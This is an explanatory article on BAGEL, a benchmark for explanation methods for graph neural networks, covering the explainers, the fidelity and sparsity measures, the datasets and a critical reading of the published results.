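# BAGEL: a benchmark for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks

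## Graph neural networks, their explainers and the design of BAGEL

BAGEL is a benchmark for methods that explain the predictions of graph neural networks (GNNs), which take a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as input. Mandeep Rathee, Thorben Funke, Avishek Anand and Megha Khosla released it as an arXiv preprint in June 2022, with public code. The benchmark applies nine explanation methods, or explainers, to four types of trained model on six datasets, and scores the results for faithfulness, sparsity, correctness and plausibility. Rathee presented it on 9 September 2024 at AIMLAI (Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence), a workshop at ECML-PKDD (*Workshop & Tutorial Program*). In *Bagel*, the slides for that talk, Rathee, Funke and colleagues (2024) count nine datasets instead of the preprint's six. A Delft bachelor's thesis by Pajari (2024) uses the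 four measures for models that predict the properties of molecules.

Before BAGEL, papers that proposed a new explainer usually tested it in their own way. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, built artificial graphs by attaching small patterns, such as a five-node "house", to a random base graph, and labelled each node by its place in the pattern. They treated the pattern as the correct explanation, so an explainer did well if it gave the pattern's edges high scores. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, reused these graphs and added two tests of their own. In networks of Bitcoin traders, they counted an account in an explanation as wrong if it had not rated the target account or had rated it negatively. They also asked ten people to rate explanations of 48 handwritten-digit graphs from 0 to 10. Results could differ even on the same test. On one artificial dataset,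 GNNExplainer had an accuracy of 0.925 in the original paper and 0.729 when Vu and Thai ran the published code with its default settings.

In the slides, Rathee and colleagues raise a deeper problem with artificial graphs. Researchers use the planted pattern to make the labels, but the trained model may not use all of it. Vu and Thai found that on some of their datasets, the model could work out a node's role without information from every node in the pattern. An explainer that correctly left out the unused nodes would get a lower score. BAGEL therefore uses only real datasets and several measures, most of which don't need a planted answer.

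### How a graph neural network makes a prediction

Six scientific papers and their citations can form a graph. Suppose paper A cites B and C, B cites D, C cites E, and E cites F. Each paper is a node, each citation is an undirected edge, and each node has a list of features, here the number of times certain words occur in the paper. In *node classification*, the model predicts a label for one node, such as the subject of paper A. In *graph classification*, it predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

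A GNN works in layers. Ying and colleagues describe a layer as three operations: every node receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages, and uses the result to update its own representation. For node $i$ at layer $l$, leaving out edge types,

$$M_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}) : j \in N_i\}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(M_i^{(l)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big),$$

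where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's list of features. Suppose the word "gene" occurs eight times in A, four times in B and never in C. A layer that averages a node with its neighbours gives A the value 4 for that word. It then multiplies the averaged features by learned weights and applies a non-linear function.

After one layer, A's representation contains information from B and C. After the second, it also contains information from D and E, which reached B and C in the first layer. F is three steps away, so it cannot affect a two-layer model's prediction for A. The nodes that can affect it, A to E, form A's *computational graph*, and an explainer only needs to consider these nodes.

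BAGEL uses four kinds of GNN, which differ mainly in how they combine neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes an average weighted by the number of links at each node. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) gives the two-layer version as $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}X\Theta^{(0)})\Theta^{(1)})$, where $X$ is the features, $\Theta$ the learned weights and $\hat{A}$ the normalised table of links. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours instead of averaging them and passes the sum through a small neural network. APPNP, from *Predict then Propagate* (2018), makes a prediction for each node from its own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges.

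In the notation of *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising* (2020), the spreading rule is $H^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\tilde{A}H^{(k-1)} + \alpha H^{(0)}$. At every step, a node mixes in its neighbours' values and adds back a share $\alpha$ of its own original prediction. In APPNP, the number of these steps determines the size of the computational graph.

An explainer takes the trained model and one prediction and returns a *mask*, which has one number for each node, edge or feature. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones. For paper A, the hard node mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) over A to E picks out A, B and D as the explanation. A soft mask such as (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) gives degrees of importance. Feature masks mark words in the same way, and edge masks mark citations. Keeping the top few entries, or everything above a threshold, turns a soft mask into a hard one, but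 the user has to choose the cut-off, and two reasonable cut-offs can give very different explanations.

### The explainers

All nine explainers are *post hoc*, meaning that they are applied to a trained model. Rathee and colleagues sort such methods into three families. Gradient methods differentiate the prediction with respect to the input, perturbation methods search for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction, and surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. BAGEL includes six gradient methods (Grad, GradInput, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, CAM and GradCAM), two perturbation methods (GNNExplainer and Zorro) and one surrogate method (PGM-Explainer).

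**Grad** is the simplest. Write $f$ for the model's output and $x_v$ for the features of node $v$. The explanation is the derivative

$$S(x_v) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}.$$

*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes this as how much a tiny change in each feature would change the classification score, and notes two common faults, noise and saturation. To see saturation in the example, suppose the predicted probability that A is about genetics rises by 0.1 with each of the first four occurrences of "gene" and then stays flat. A contains the word eight times, so the derivative there is zero and the word gets no importance, although it raised the probability by 0.4.

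**GradInput** multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, $S(x_v) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} \odot x_v$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example the score is still zero, since eight times zero is zero. Multiplying by the value also gives any word missing from the paper a score of zero, even if the model relied on its absence.

**Integrated Gradients** (IG) deals with saturation directly. It picks a baseline input $x'$, all zeros or all ones, moves in a straight line from there to the real input, and accumulates the derivative on the way:

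$$S(x_v) = (x_v - x') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x_v - x')\big)}{\partial x_v}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the slope for "gene" is 0.1 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so it averages 0.05. Multiplying this by eight gives 0.4, the word's full effect.

**SmoothGrad** is aimed mostly at noise. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes Grad for each noisy copy, and averages:

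$$\hat{S}(x_v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} S\big(x_v + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

This helps with saturation only if $\sigma$ is large enough. In the example, "gene" gets some credit only if the noise pushes a few copies below four occurrences.

These four methods score each feature of each node. Scoring a node as a whole takes a further step, such as adding up its features' gradients, as Vu and Thai did for the gradient baseline in their own experiments.

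**CAM** (class activation mapping) applies only to graph classification, and only to models that end in a particular way: after the last layer $L$ the model averages the representations of all the nodes and applies one layer of learned weights $w$ to the average. CAM applies the same weights to each node separately,

$$S(\mathcal{G}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k X_k^{(L)}\Big),$$

where $X_k^{(L)}$ holds the $k$th entry of every node's final representation and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because averaging is linear, the graph's score before the final activation is exactly the average of the node scores before the ReLU. What CAM does not show is where a node's final representation came from. By the last layer each node has already absorbed its neighbours, so a high score may belong partly to them.

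**GradCAM** drops the requirement on how the model ends. It replaces $w_k$ with the average derivative of the output with respect to the $k$th entry,

$$g_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{u,k}^{(L)}}, \qquad S(\mathcal{G}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_k X_k^{(L)}\Big),$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes and $|V|$ their number. For a model that does end in plain averaging and one linear layer, the derivative of the score before the final activation is just $w_k/|V|$, and GradCAM then ranks the nodes exactly as CAM does.

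**GNNExplainer** learns its mask by optimisation. Ying and colleagues look for a small subgraph $G_S$ of the computational graph, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the trained model fixes $H(Y)$, the task comes down to finding the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. A graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ sets of edges to choose from, far too many to try. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1. It multiplies the table of links $A_c$ by $\sigma(M)$, where $M$ is a table of adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes them into that range, runs the model on the weakened graph, and adjusts $M$ by gradient descent to minimise

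$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X = X_c\big),$$

where $y$ is the class the model originally predicted. A penalty on the sum of the mask keeps the explanation small, and a penalty on the entropy of its entries pushes them towards 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer learns a feature mask at the same time. Ying and colleagues fill in masked features with values drawn from the data, because a feature can matter to a prediction even when its value is close to zero, and setting it to zero would then barely change the prediction. Their justification for giving edges fractional weights is weaker, because it relies on an inequality for convex functions and neural networks are not convex. They defend the step by the quality of the explanations it gave in experiments. BAGEL uses GNNExplainer's soft masks and gets node scores by splitting each edge's score between the two nodes it connects.

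**PGM-Explainer** treats the model as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. The procedure of Vu and Thai has three steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the graph. In each copy, every node has a fixed probability of losing its own features and getting the average over all nodes instead. For node classification, record which nodes changed and which nodes' predictions shifted significantly. Vu and Thai used between 400 and 4,000 copies.
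2. Test which nodes' records depend statistically on the target's, and use those tests to discard the nodes that do not matter.
3. Fit a Bayesian network to the nodes that remain. This is a diagram of arrows between variables, with a conditional probability attached to each variable.

Many networks could fit the same records, so the third step chooses the one with the highest BIC score, which is the log-likelihood of the records minus $\frac{\log n}{2}$ for each free parameter, with $n$ the number of copies. An extra arrow raises the score only if it increases the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for the parameters it adds. Vu and Thai prove that the second step keeps everything statistically relevant to the target, provided some Bayesian network matches the dependencies in the data exactly.

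The resulting network contains conditional probabilities as well as a list of nodes. In one of Vu and Thai's examples, the probability of the model's prediction is 47.2% when nothing is known about the neighbourhood and 65.8% once the state of one neighbour is known. Vu and Thai consider these probabilities the main advance over methods that score each part of the input separately. BAGEL keeps only the list of nodes, as a hard mask, so it does not evaluate PGM-Explainer's conditional probabilities.

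The ninth explainer, **Zorro**, comes from the same four researchers as BAGEL. It adds nodes and features to its explanation one at a time until random changes to the rest of the input rarely alter the prediction. Zorro handles only node classification, while CAM and GradCAM handle only graph classification, so BAGEL never compares all nine on one dataset.

### The four measures

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation captures what the model relied on. BAGEL tests it in two ways. The first, RDT-Fidelity, is the share of trials in which the prediction stays the same when random values replace everything outside the explanation. The second measures how much the predicted probability falls when only the explanation is kept (sufficiency) or only the explanation is removed (comprehensiveness).

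*Sparsity* is the entropy of the mask, and lower values mean more concentrated explanations. BAGEL measures it because an explainer could otherwise score perfectly on faithfulness by returning the entire input.

*Correctness* is the number of deliberately added edges that an explainer finds after those edges have changed the model's prediction.

*Plausibility* is the agreement between an explanation and the reasons that human annotators marked.

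BAGEL uses faithfulness, sparsity and correctness to judge the explainer, and plausibility to judge the model as seen through the explainer. If an explanation misses the words that the annotators marked, the plausibility score does not show whether the model relied on other words or the explainer picked out the wrong ones.

### The datasets

Three of the six datasets are citation graphs much like the example above, only larger. The other three are collections of separate graphs.

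| Dataset | Task | Size | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Subject of a paper (node) | 2,708 papers | RDT-Fidelity, sparsity, correctness |
| CiteSeer | Subject of a paper (node) | 3,327 papers | RDT-Fidelity, sparsity, correctness |
| PubMed | Subject of a paper (node) | 19,717 papers | RDT-Fidelity, sparsity |
| MUTAG | Whether a compound causes mutations in a bacterium (graph) | 188 molecules, 17.9 nodes on average | RDT-Fidelity |
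| PROTEINS | Enzyme or not (graph) | 1,113 proteins, 39.1 nodes on average | RDT-Fidelity |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative (graph) | 2,000 reviews, 500.8 nodes on average | Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, plausibility |

BAGEL does not evaluate any dataset on every measure. In particular, no dataset is tested for both correctness and plausibility, so the benchmark cannot show whether an explainer that finds planted edges also matches human explanations on the same data. Ying and colleagues use the name MUTAG for a different collection, of 4,337 molecules, so their results are not comparable with those on BAGEL's MUTAG.

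On the citation graphs, the models train on only 20 labelled papers per subject, with 500 papers for validation and 1,000 for testing. For the correctness test, they instead train on every paper outside the validation and test sets. Some of the models are poor. GIN classifies 48% of CiteSeer's test papers correctly, against 66% to 68% for the other three models, and both GAT and APPNP reach only 58% on PROTEINS, which has two classes. This doesn't invalidate the faithfulness tests, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a poor model, but it means some of the explanations are of predictions little better than guesses.

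Movie Reviews began as a text dataset in which annotators had marked the passages that showed a review to be positive or negative. BAGEL turns each review into a graph. It removes very common words such as "the" and "a", makes each remaining word a node, and links all words that fall within a sliding window of three. "The plot barely holds together" becomes four nodes, with "plot" linked to "barely" and "holds", "barely" linked to "holds" and "together", and "holds" linked to "together". Each node's features are its word's GloVe vector, 300 numbers that another model had already computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A two-layer GNN then processes the graph and pools the word representations into one prediction.

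The published averages imply that the Movie Reviews graphs are long strips that follow the order of the text. Under the window rule, a review of $n$ words has $2n-3$ links, or $4n-6$ if each link is counted once in each direction. For the average of 500.8 words, the second formula gives about 1,997, and BAGEL reports an average of 1,997.5 edges. A repeated word must therefore nearly always get a separate node for each occurrence. Two layers carry information at most four words along the strip in either direction. The graphs have none of the branching and clustering of a citation network, so an explainer's success on them may not carry over to one.

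The dataset also has its own faithfulness tests because of its features. A single entry of a GloVe vector means nothing to a reader, so explanations based on features would be of little use. BAGEL therefore scores explanations of reviews by the words they select, and removes words instead of randomising features.

### Declared limits

BAGEL covers only post-hoc explanations. It leaves out models that are interpretable by design, whose structure shows how they reach a prediction, and counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The paper recommends extending the benchmark to graphs with more varied properties.

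BAGEL also doesn't include trials with human users. Khosla's reason, given on the research page *Explainable and privacy preserving graph ML*, is that graphs are so abstract that human evaluation is usually impossible. The digit graphs that Vu and Thai showed to their ten raters were an exception, because a person can see the digit. Movie Reviews avoids the difficulty because its annotators read ordinary text and never saw a graph or an explanation. Their marks can be used to check whether an explanation resembles human reasons, but not whether it would help anybody. In the 2024 slides, Rathee and colleagues quote a definition under which a good explanation should also be useful for its receiver's goals, and none of the four measures tests for that.

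## Faithfulness and sparsity when features are randomised

BAGEL uses RDT-Fidelity to score explanations on five of its six datasets. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure in *ZORRO*, along with the explainer of that name.

### How RDT-Fidelity works

Let $X$ be the table of features for the nodes in the computational graph, $M$ the mask, $Z$ a table of random values and $f$ the class that the model predicts. The altered input and the score are

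$$Y_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M), \qquad \mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[\mathbb{1}_{f(X) = f(Y_S)}\big].$$

A hard mask keeps an entry of the table only if the explanation includes both its node and its feature. The procedure replaces every other entry with a random value drawn from those the same feature takes across the dataset. The edges stay as they are. The model then runs on the altered table, and the score is the share of runs that return the original class. Funke and colleagues use 100 runs per explanation.

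Suppose a model adds up three binary features and predicts "yes" when the total is at least two. The input is (1, 1, 1), and a randomly drawn feature is 1 with probability 0.3. An empty explanation fixes nothing, so the prediction stays "yes" only if at least two of the three random features are 1. The score is the probability of this, $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$. If the explanation fixes one feature, at least one of the other two must be 1, and the score is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. If it fixes two, the prediction is always "yes" and the score is 1.0.

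Any two of the three features would work equally well. A perfect score therefore means that an explanation is enough for the prediction, but others may be enough too. In real models, Funke and colleagues found between two and ten non-overlapping explanations for about half of the 300 nodes they studied, each scoring at least 0.85.

The same paper defines the *stability* of an explanation as 1 divided by 1 plus the variance of the outcome across runs. Each run either preserves the prediction or doesn't, so an explanation with RDT-Fidelity $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ and stability

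$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, this gives a stability of 0.86 for the empty explanation and 0.80 for the one-feature one. The empty explanation scores higher because it fails more consistently. Funke and colleagues recognise the problem and require high fidelity as well as low variance. Above $p = 0.5$, stability rises with fidelity, so Rathee and colleagues can write that high RDT-Fidelity implies high stability. But stability adds no new evidence about an explanation, because the formula computes it from fidelity alone.

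Funke and colleagues argue against setting the missing values to zero, although this would be simpler than drawing them at random. Zero may have its own meaning in some datasets. Also, a feature is irrelevant when its value makes no difference, and testing one fixed value cannot establish that. They give the example of a model that predicts class 1 whenever the features of four nodes add up to zero or more. This model still predicts class 1 when every feature is set to zero, so even an empty explanation would count as faithful.

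Rathee and colleagues add that drawing values from the data keeps the altered inputs in the same distribution as the originals. This is true of each feature alone but not of combinations of features. If two words nearly always occur together, drawing their values separately will often produce one without the other.

### Zorro and the citation datasets

Zorro looks for a small explanation with high RDT-Fidelity. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so it builds the explanation greedily:

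1. Score every node on its own with all features kept, and every feature on its own with all nodes kept. Start the explanation with the highest scorer.
2. From the rankings in step 1, take the ten best remaining nodes and the ten best remaining features. Try each as an addition and keep the one that raises RDT-Fidelity most.
3. Repeat step 2 until the score passes a threshold, which is 0.98 in BAGEL.

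These are BAGEL's results on Cora:

| Explainer | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Grad | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| GradInput | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
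| Empty explanation | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

An empty explanation sets the floor for faithfulness scores, because the model is given only noise. On Cora, which has seven classes, the model then returns its original prediction about as often as chance (one in seven, or 0.14). On PubMed, which has three classes, the floor is between 0.36 and 0.42, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive there than on Cora.

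Zorro's scores are slightly below its threshold of 0.98, probably because the search stops at the first estimate above that value, and some of those estimates are too high by chance. This fits the results of Funke and colleagues, who varied the number of runs used for each estimate. Explanations found with 10 runs scored only 0.88 when checked with 100 new runs, while those found with 100 runs scored 0.97.

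Zorro's lead is hard to interpret, because Zorro maximises the score that BAGEL uses to evaluate it, and the same four researchers designed both. Most of the table also adds no new evidence. The rows for Zorro, PGM-Explainer, GNNExplainer, Grad, GradInput and the empty explanation match the Zorro paper to two decimals on all three citation datasets and all four models, even though BAGEL describes a sample of 700 nodes for PubMed and the Zorro paper one of 300. The researchers most likely reused these rows and added only SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

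The Zorro paper contains two tests that Zorro does not optimise for. One is *validity*, which measures whether the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is set to zero. On Cora with GCN, Zorro scores 1.00, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer 0.89, and Grad 0.26. Zorro has the highest validity on every combination of citation dataset and model. It does worse on a much denser graph of Amazon products. Its explanations of GAT there have an RDT-Fidelity of 0.98 but a validity of only 0.47, against 0.75 for GNNExplainer, so high RDT-Fidelity doesn't guarantee success even on a closely related test.

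In the other test, Funke and colleagues explained the prediction for every training paper in Cora, added up the feature masks, and trained a new GCN on only the top-ranked words. With ten words chosen by Zorro, test accuracy was 0.72, against 0.79 with all 1,433 words. With 100 words, accuracy fell by less than 0.01. This is better evidence for Zorro because the scoring doesn't use RDT-Fidelity. However, the test covers only one model on one dataset, and it measures which words are useful overall, not whether each explanation is right. Grad and GradInput also beat GNNExplainer here, the reverse of their order in BAGEL's table.

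### Sparsity

To measure sparsity, BAGEL divides each mask value by the total, so that the values sum to one, and takes the entropy of the result:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{\phi \in M} p(\phi) \log p(\phi).$$

A hard mask with $n$ nodes has an entropy of $\log n$, so $e^H$ converts an entropy $H$ into an effective number of nodes. This conversion, which appears in neither paper, makes the results easier to read. On Cora with GCN, where the median computational graph has 19 nodes, Zorro's 1.58 corresponds to about 5 nodes, PGM-Explainer's 2.06 to about 8 and GNNExplainer's 2.48 to about 12. Entropies from different datasets are not comparable, because the computational graphs differ in size. GNNExplainer's entropy is much lower on CiteSeer, at 1.67 or about 5 nodes, but the median graph there has only 7.

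Rathee and colleagues write that Zorro is sparser than PGM-Explainer on every model except GIN. GAT on PubMed is another exception, where Zorro scores 1.31 and PGM-Explainer scores 1.16.

A low entropy score means a sparse explanation, which is easy to get backwards. BAGEL describes near-uniform masks as having "high sparsity", while the Zorro paper describes them as having "low sparsity". *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks* (Janczak, 2024), a Delft bachelor's thesis, prints BAGEL's entropy formula but treats higher values as sparser. It recommends GIN for its concise explanations because GIN scored 0.034, against 0.025 for GCN and 0.018 for GraphSAGE, another type of GNN. Under the printed formula, GIN's explanations would be the least concise of the three. But an entropy of 0.034 would mean that almost the whole mask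 is on one protein, which is implausible for a method that looks for groups of proteins. The code may therefore have computed a rescaled score for which higher does mean sparser.

BAGEL reports entropy only for nodes, but the Zorro paper also reports it for features. The highest possible feature entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 7.27 for Cora (1,433 features), 8.22 for CiteSeer (3,703) and 6.21 for PubMed (500). GNNExplainer's feature entropy is 7.27, 8.21 and 6.21 on these datasets, whichever model it explains, so it gives nearly the same weight to every feature. Zorro's entropy of 2.69 on Cora with GCN corresponds to equal weight on about 15 features.

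Feature sparsity also changes the comparison with PGM-Explainer, which selects nodes and keeps all their features. On Cora with GCN, its typical explanation keeps about 11,000 entries of the feature table (8 nodes × 1,433 features). Zorro keeps about 75 (5 nodes × 15 features) and still has higher fidelity.

More recent work also supports reading fidelity and sparsity together. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce an explanation as part of each prediction. On a dataset of molecules, running a GAT on its own explanation changed only 0.37% of its predictions, but the explanation kept 88.66% of the average edge's weight. When they lowered the weights of edges with unstable scores, the average weight fell to 74.17% and agreement with the known correct explanations improved, but the share of changed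 predictions rose to 1.22%. This increase is small, but the better explanations would have looked worse on fidelity alone.

### The scale of soft masks

With a hard mask, each entry in the altered input is either real or random. With a soft mask, the formula blends the two, so the score depends on the absolute size of the mask values as well as their order. For example, a mask value of 0.9 gives 90% of the real value plus 10% of a random one.

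In the three-feature model, a mask that gives every feature the same value contains no information about which features are important, but it can still get a perfect RDT-Fidelity. If the value is 0.25, RDT-Fidelity is 0.216, the same as for the empty explanation. At 0.5 it is 0.657, higher than the 0.51 for a hard mask that keeps one feature. At 0.8 it is 1.0. The entropy is the same in all three cases because its calculation first divides the mask by its total.

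Rathee and colleagues describe that division for entropy but don't describe any rescaling for RDT-Fidelity. Raw gradients can be very small, and a mask of tiny values turns the input into almost pure noise. This is consistent with the published scores, in which GradInput exactly matches the empty explanation on all twelve combinations of citation dataset and model, and Grad is never more than 0.02 above it.

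An appendix to the Zorro paper provides a check. Funke and colleagues turned soft masks into hard ones by keeping the top 30% of the entries in each, which removes the effect of scale and gives Grad and GNNExplainer explanations of nearly equal size. On Cora, RDT-Fidelity changed as follows:

| Mask | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad, soft | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grad, top 30% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
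| GNNExplainer, soft | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GNNExplainer, top 30% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

GNNExplainer beats Grad on all twelve combinations with soft masks, but Grad wins eight of them when only the top 30% of features are kept. Grad's validity on Cora with GCN also rises, from 0.26 to 0.91, so the validity results have the same weakness. Grad seems to come last in BAGEL's table mostly because of scale, and the retraining test, which overall scale doesn't affect, supports this. Zorro's advantage holds up better, since on Cora it scores higher with about 15 words than the top-30% masks do with 430.

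In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) identified a further problem with blending in explainers that multiply the messages between nodes by a mask. Multiplication shrinks the messages, and the shrinkage accumulates over the layers, so a prediction can change because the signal is weaker even if the mask keeps the right information. To test this, they used the known correct explanations as masks on a dataset about counting rings in molecules. On their normalised scale, the model's support for its original prediction fell by 0.57 with multiplication, but by only 0.02 when they replaced the unselected messages with random ones of the same length.

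RDT-Fidelity mostly avoids this problem with hard masks, since it substitutes values of a typical size, but not with soft masks. For features that average around zero, adding half of a real value to half of an unrelated random one halves the expected squared size. Luo and colleagues instead weight the two values by $\sqrt{\rho}$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the mask value, which keeps the expected squared size constant. BAGEL could adopt the same weights, but its scores would still depend on the overall scale of the mask.

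### Graph classification

Rathee and colleagues sampled 50 graphs from each of the two molecular datasets, to which Zorro does not apply. The table gives the scores of the six gradient methods as a range because they differ by at most 0.02 on the same model and dataset.

| Dataset and model | PGM-Explainer | GNNExplainer | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.38–0.39 |
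| MUTAG, GAT | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.59 |
| MUTAG, APPNP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| PROTEINS, GCN | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| PROTEINS, GAT | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.90–0.92 |
| PROTEINS, GIN | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.89–0.90 |
| PROTEINS, APPNP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.95 |

Rathee and colleagues conclude that all the methods do relatively well except on GCN. The PROTEINS results don't fit that conclusion, since the gradient methods score 0.93 on GCN and GNNExplainer does badly on three of the four models.

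The larger difficulty is that BAGEL gives no score for the empty explanation on these datasets. Both have two classes, and that score could be very high. If a model assigns nearly every random input to one class, an empty explanation preserves the prediction for every graph the model had already put in that class. Six different gradient methods have almost identical scores, as one would expect if their masks were again so small that the model's input was mostly noise. In that case, 0.93 on PROTEINS and 0.38 on MUTAG would both be the scores of an empty explanation, and GNNExplainer's 0.23 would be worse than no explanation.

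GAT and APPNP have low accuracy on PROTEINS, which suggests they might predict the same class for almost every graph. A model that always predicted the same class would score 1.00 with every explainer. Neither model does, although APPNP comes close, so neither always predicts the same class. They could still strongly favour one class, but BAGEL doesn't report how often each model predicts each class.

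Janczak trained ten models of each type and found that some of the GINs and GCNs always returned the same class. Any explanation of such a model has an RDT-Fidelity of 1, which would inflate an average such as the 0.88 that the thesis reports for GIN.

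## Faithfulness when parts of the graph are removed

On Movie Reviews, BAGEL keeps or removes whole words instead of randomising their GloVe features, whose individual entries mean nothing to a reader. Rathee and colleagues score the effect using sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures adapted from ERASER, a 2019 benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues for language models that give reasons for their answers.

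### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $f(\mathcal{G})_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$ for the whole graph $\mathcal{G}$, and let $\mathcal{G}'$ be the part that the explanation selects. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\mathcal{G})_j - f(\mathcal{G}')_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(\mathcal{G})_j - f(\mathcal{G} \setminus \mathcal{G}')_j.$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the predicted probability. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a low score means the explanation is sufficient.

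A soft mask ranks the words but doesn't fix how many to select. BAGEL takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, which for an average review is about 5, 25, 50, 100 and 250 words, and averages the five results. Suppose the model gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive:

| Share of words selected | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with only these words | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | |
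| Fall from 0.90 (sufficiency) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Probability without these words | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Fall from 0.90 (comprehensiveness) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Only the ranking of the words by mask value matters here, not the absolute size of the values, which distorted the RDT-Fidelity of the gradient methods.

Low comprehensiveness can result from redundant evidence in the input rather than a flaw in the explainer. If a review praises a film in ten sentences and any one of them is enough for the model to make the same prediction, an explanation containing one of those sentences has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero.

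### Results on Movie Reviews

Each cell gives sufficiency first and comprehensiveness second:

| Model | GNNExplainer | Grad | GradInput | Integrated Gradients | CAM | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.56, −0.01 | 0.02, 0.39 | 0.07, 0.36 | 0.11, 0.38 | 0.41, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.29 |
| GAT | 0.47, 0.03 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.21 | 0.11, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.27 |
| GIN | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.27 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.27 |
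| APPNP | 0.48, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.39, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.28 |

SmoothGrad, which the table omits, is within 0.02 of Integrated Gradients on GAT, GIN and APPNP.

GradCAM has the lowest sufficiency on every model, though Grad ties with it on GCN and has higher comprehensiveness there. Rathee and colleagues write that GNNExplainer is worst on both measures, which is true for GCN and GAT but not for APPNP or GIN. On APPNP, CAM has slightly lower comprehensiveness than GNNExplainer. On GIN, GNNExplainer is in the middle on sufficiency and second best on comprehensiveness.

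GNNExplainer's 0.56 on GCN is worse than it may look, because the words it kept favoured the opposite class on average, assuming that $j$ is the class the model originally predicted. With two classes, a completely undecided model gives each a probability of 0.5, so words that left the model undecided could not have caused a fall of more than 0.50.

The gap between CAM and GradCAM on GCN is also odd, because the two methods can produce identical rankings on the kind of model that CAM requires. The gap may arise because GradCAM, as BAGEL defines it, differentiates the output after the final activation. If that activation turns two class scores into probabilities, GradCAM weights each entry by the difference between the two classes' weights. CAM uses only one class's weights, so it also assigns importance to words that support both classes equally.

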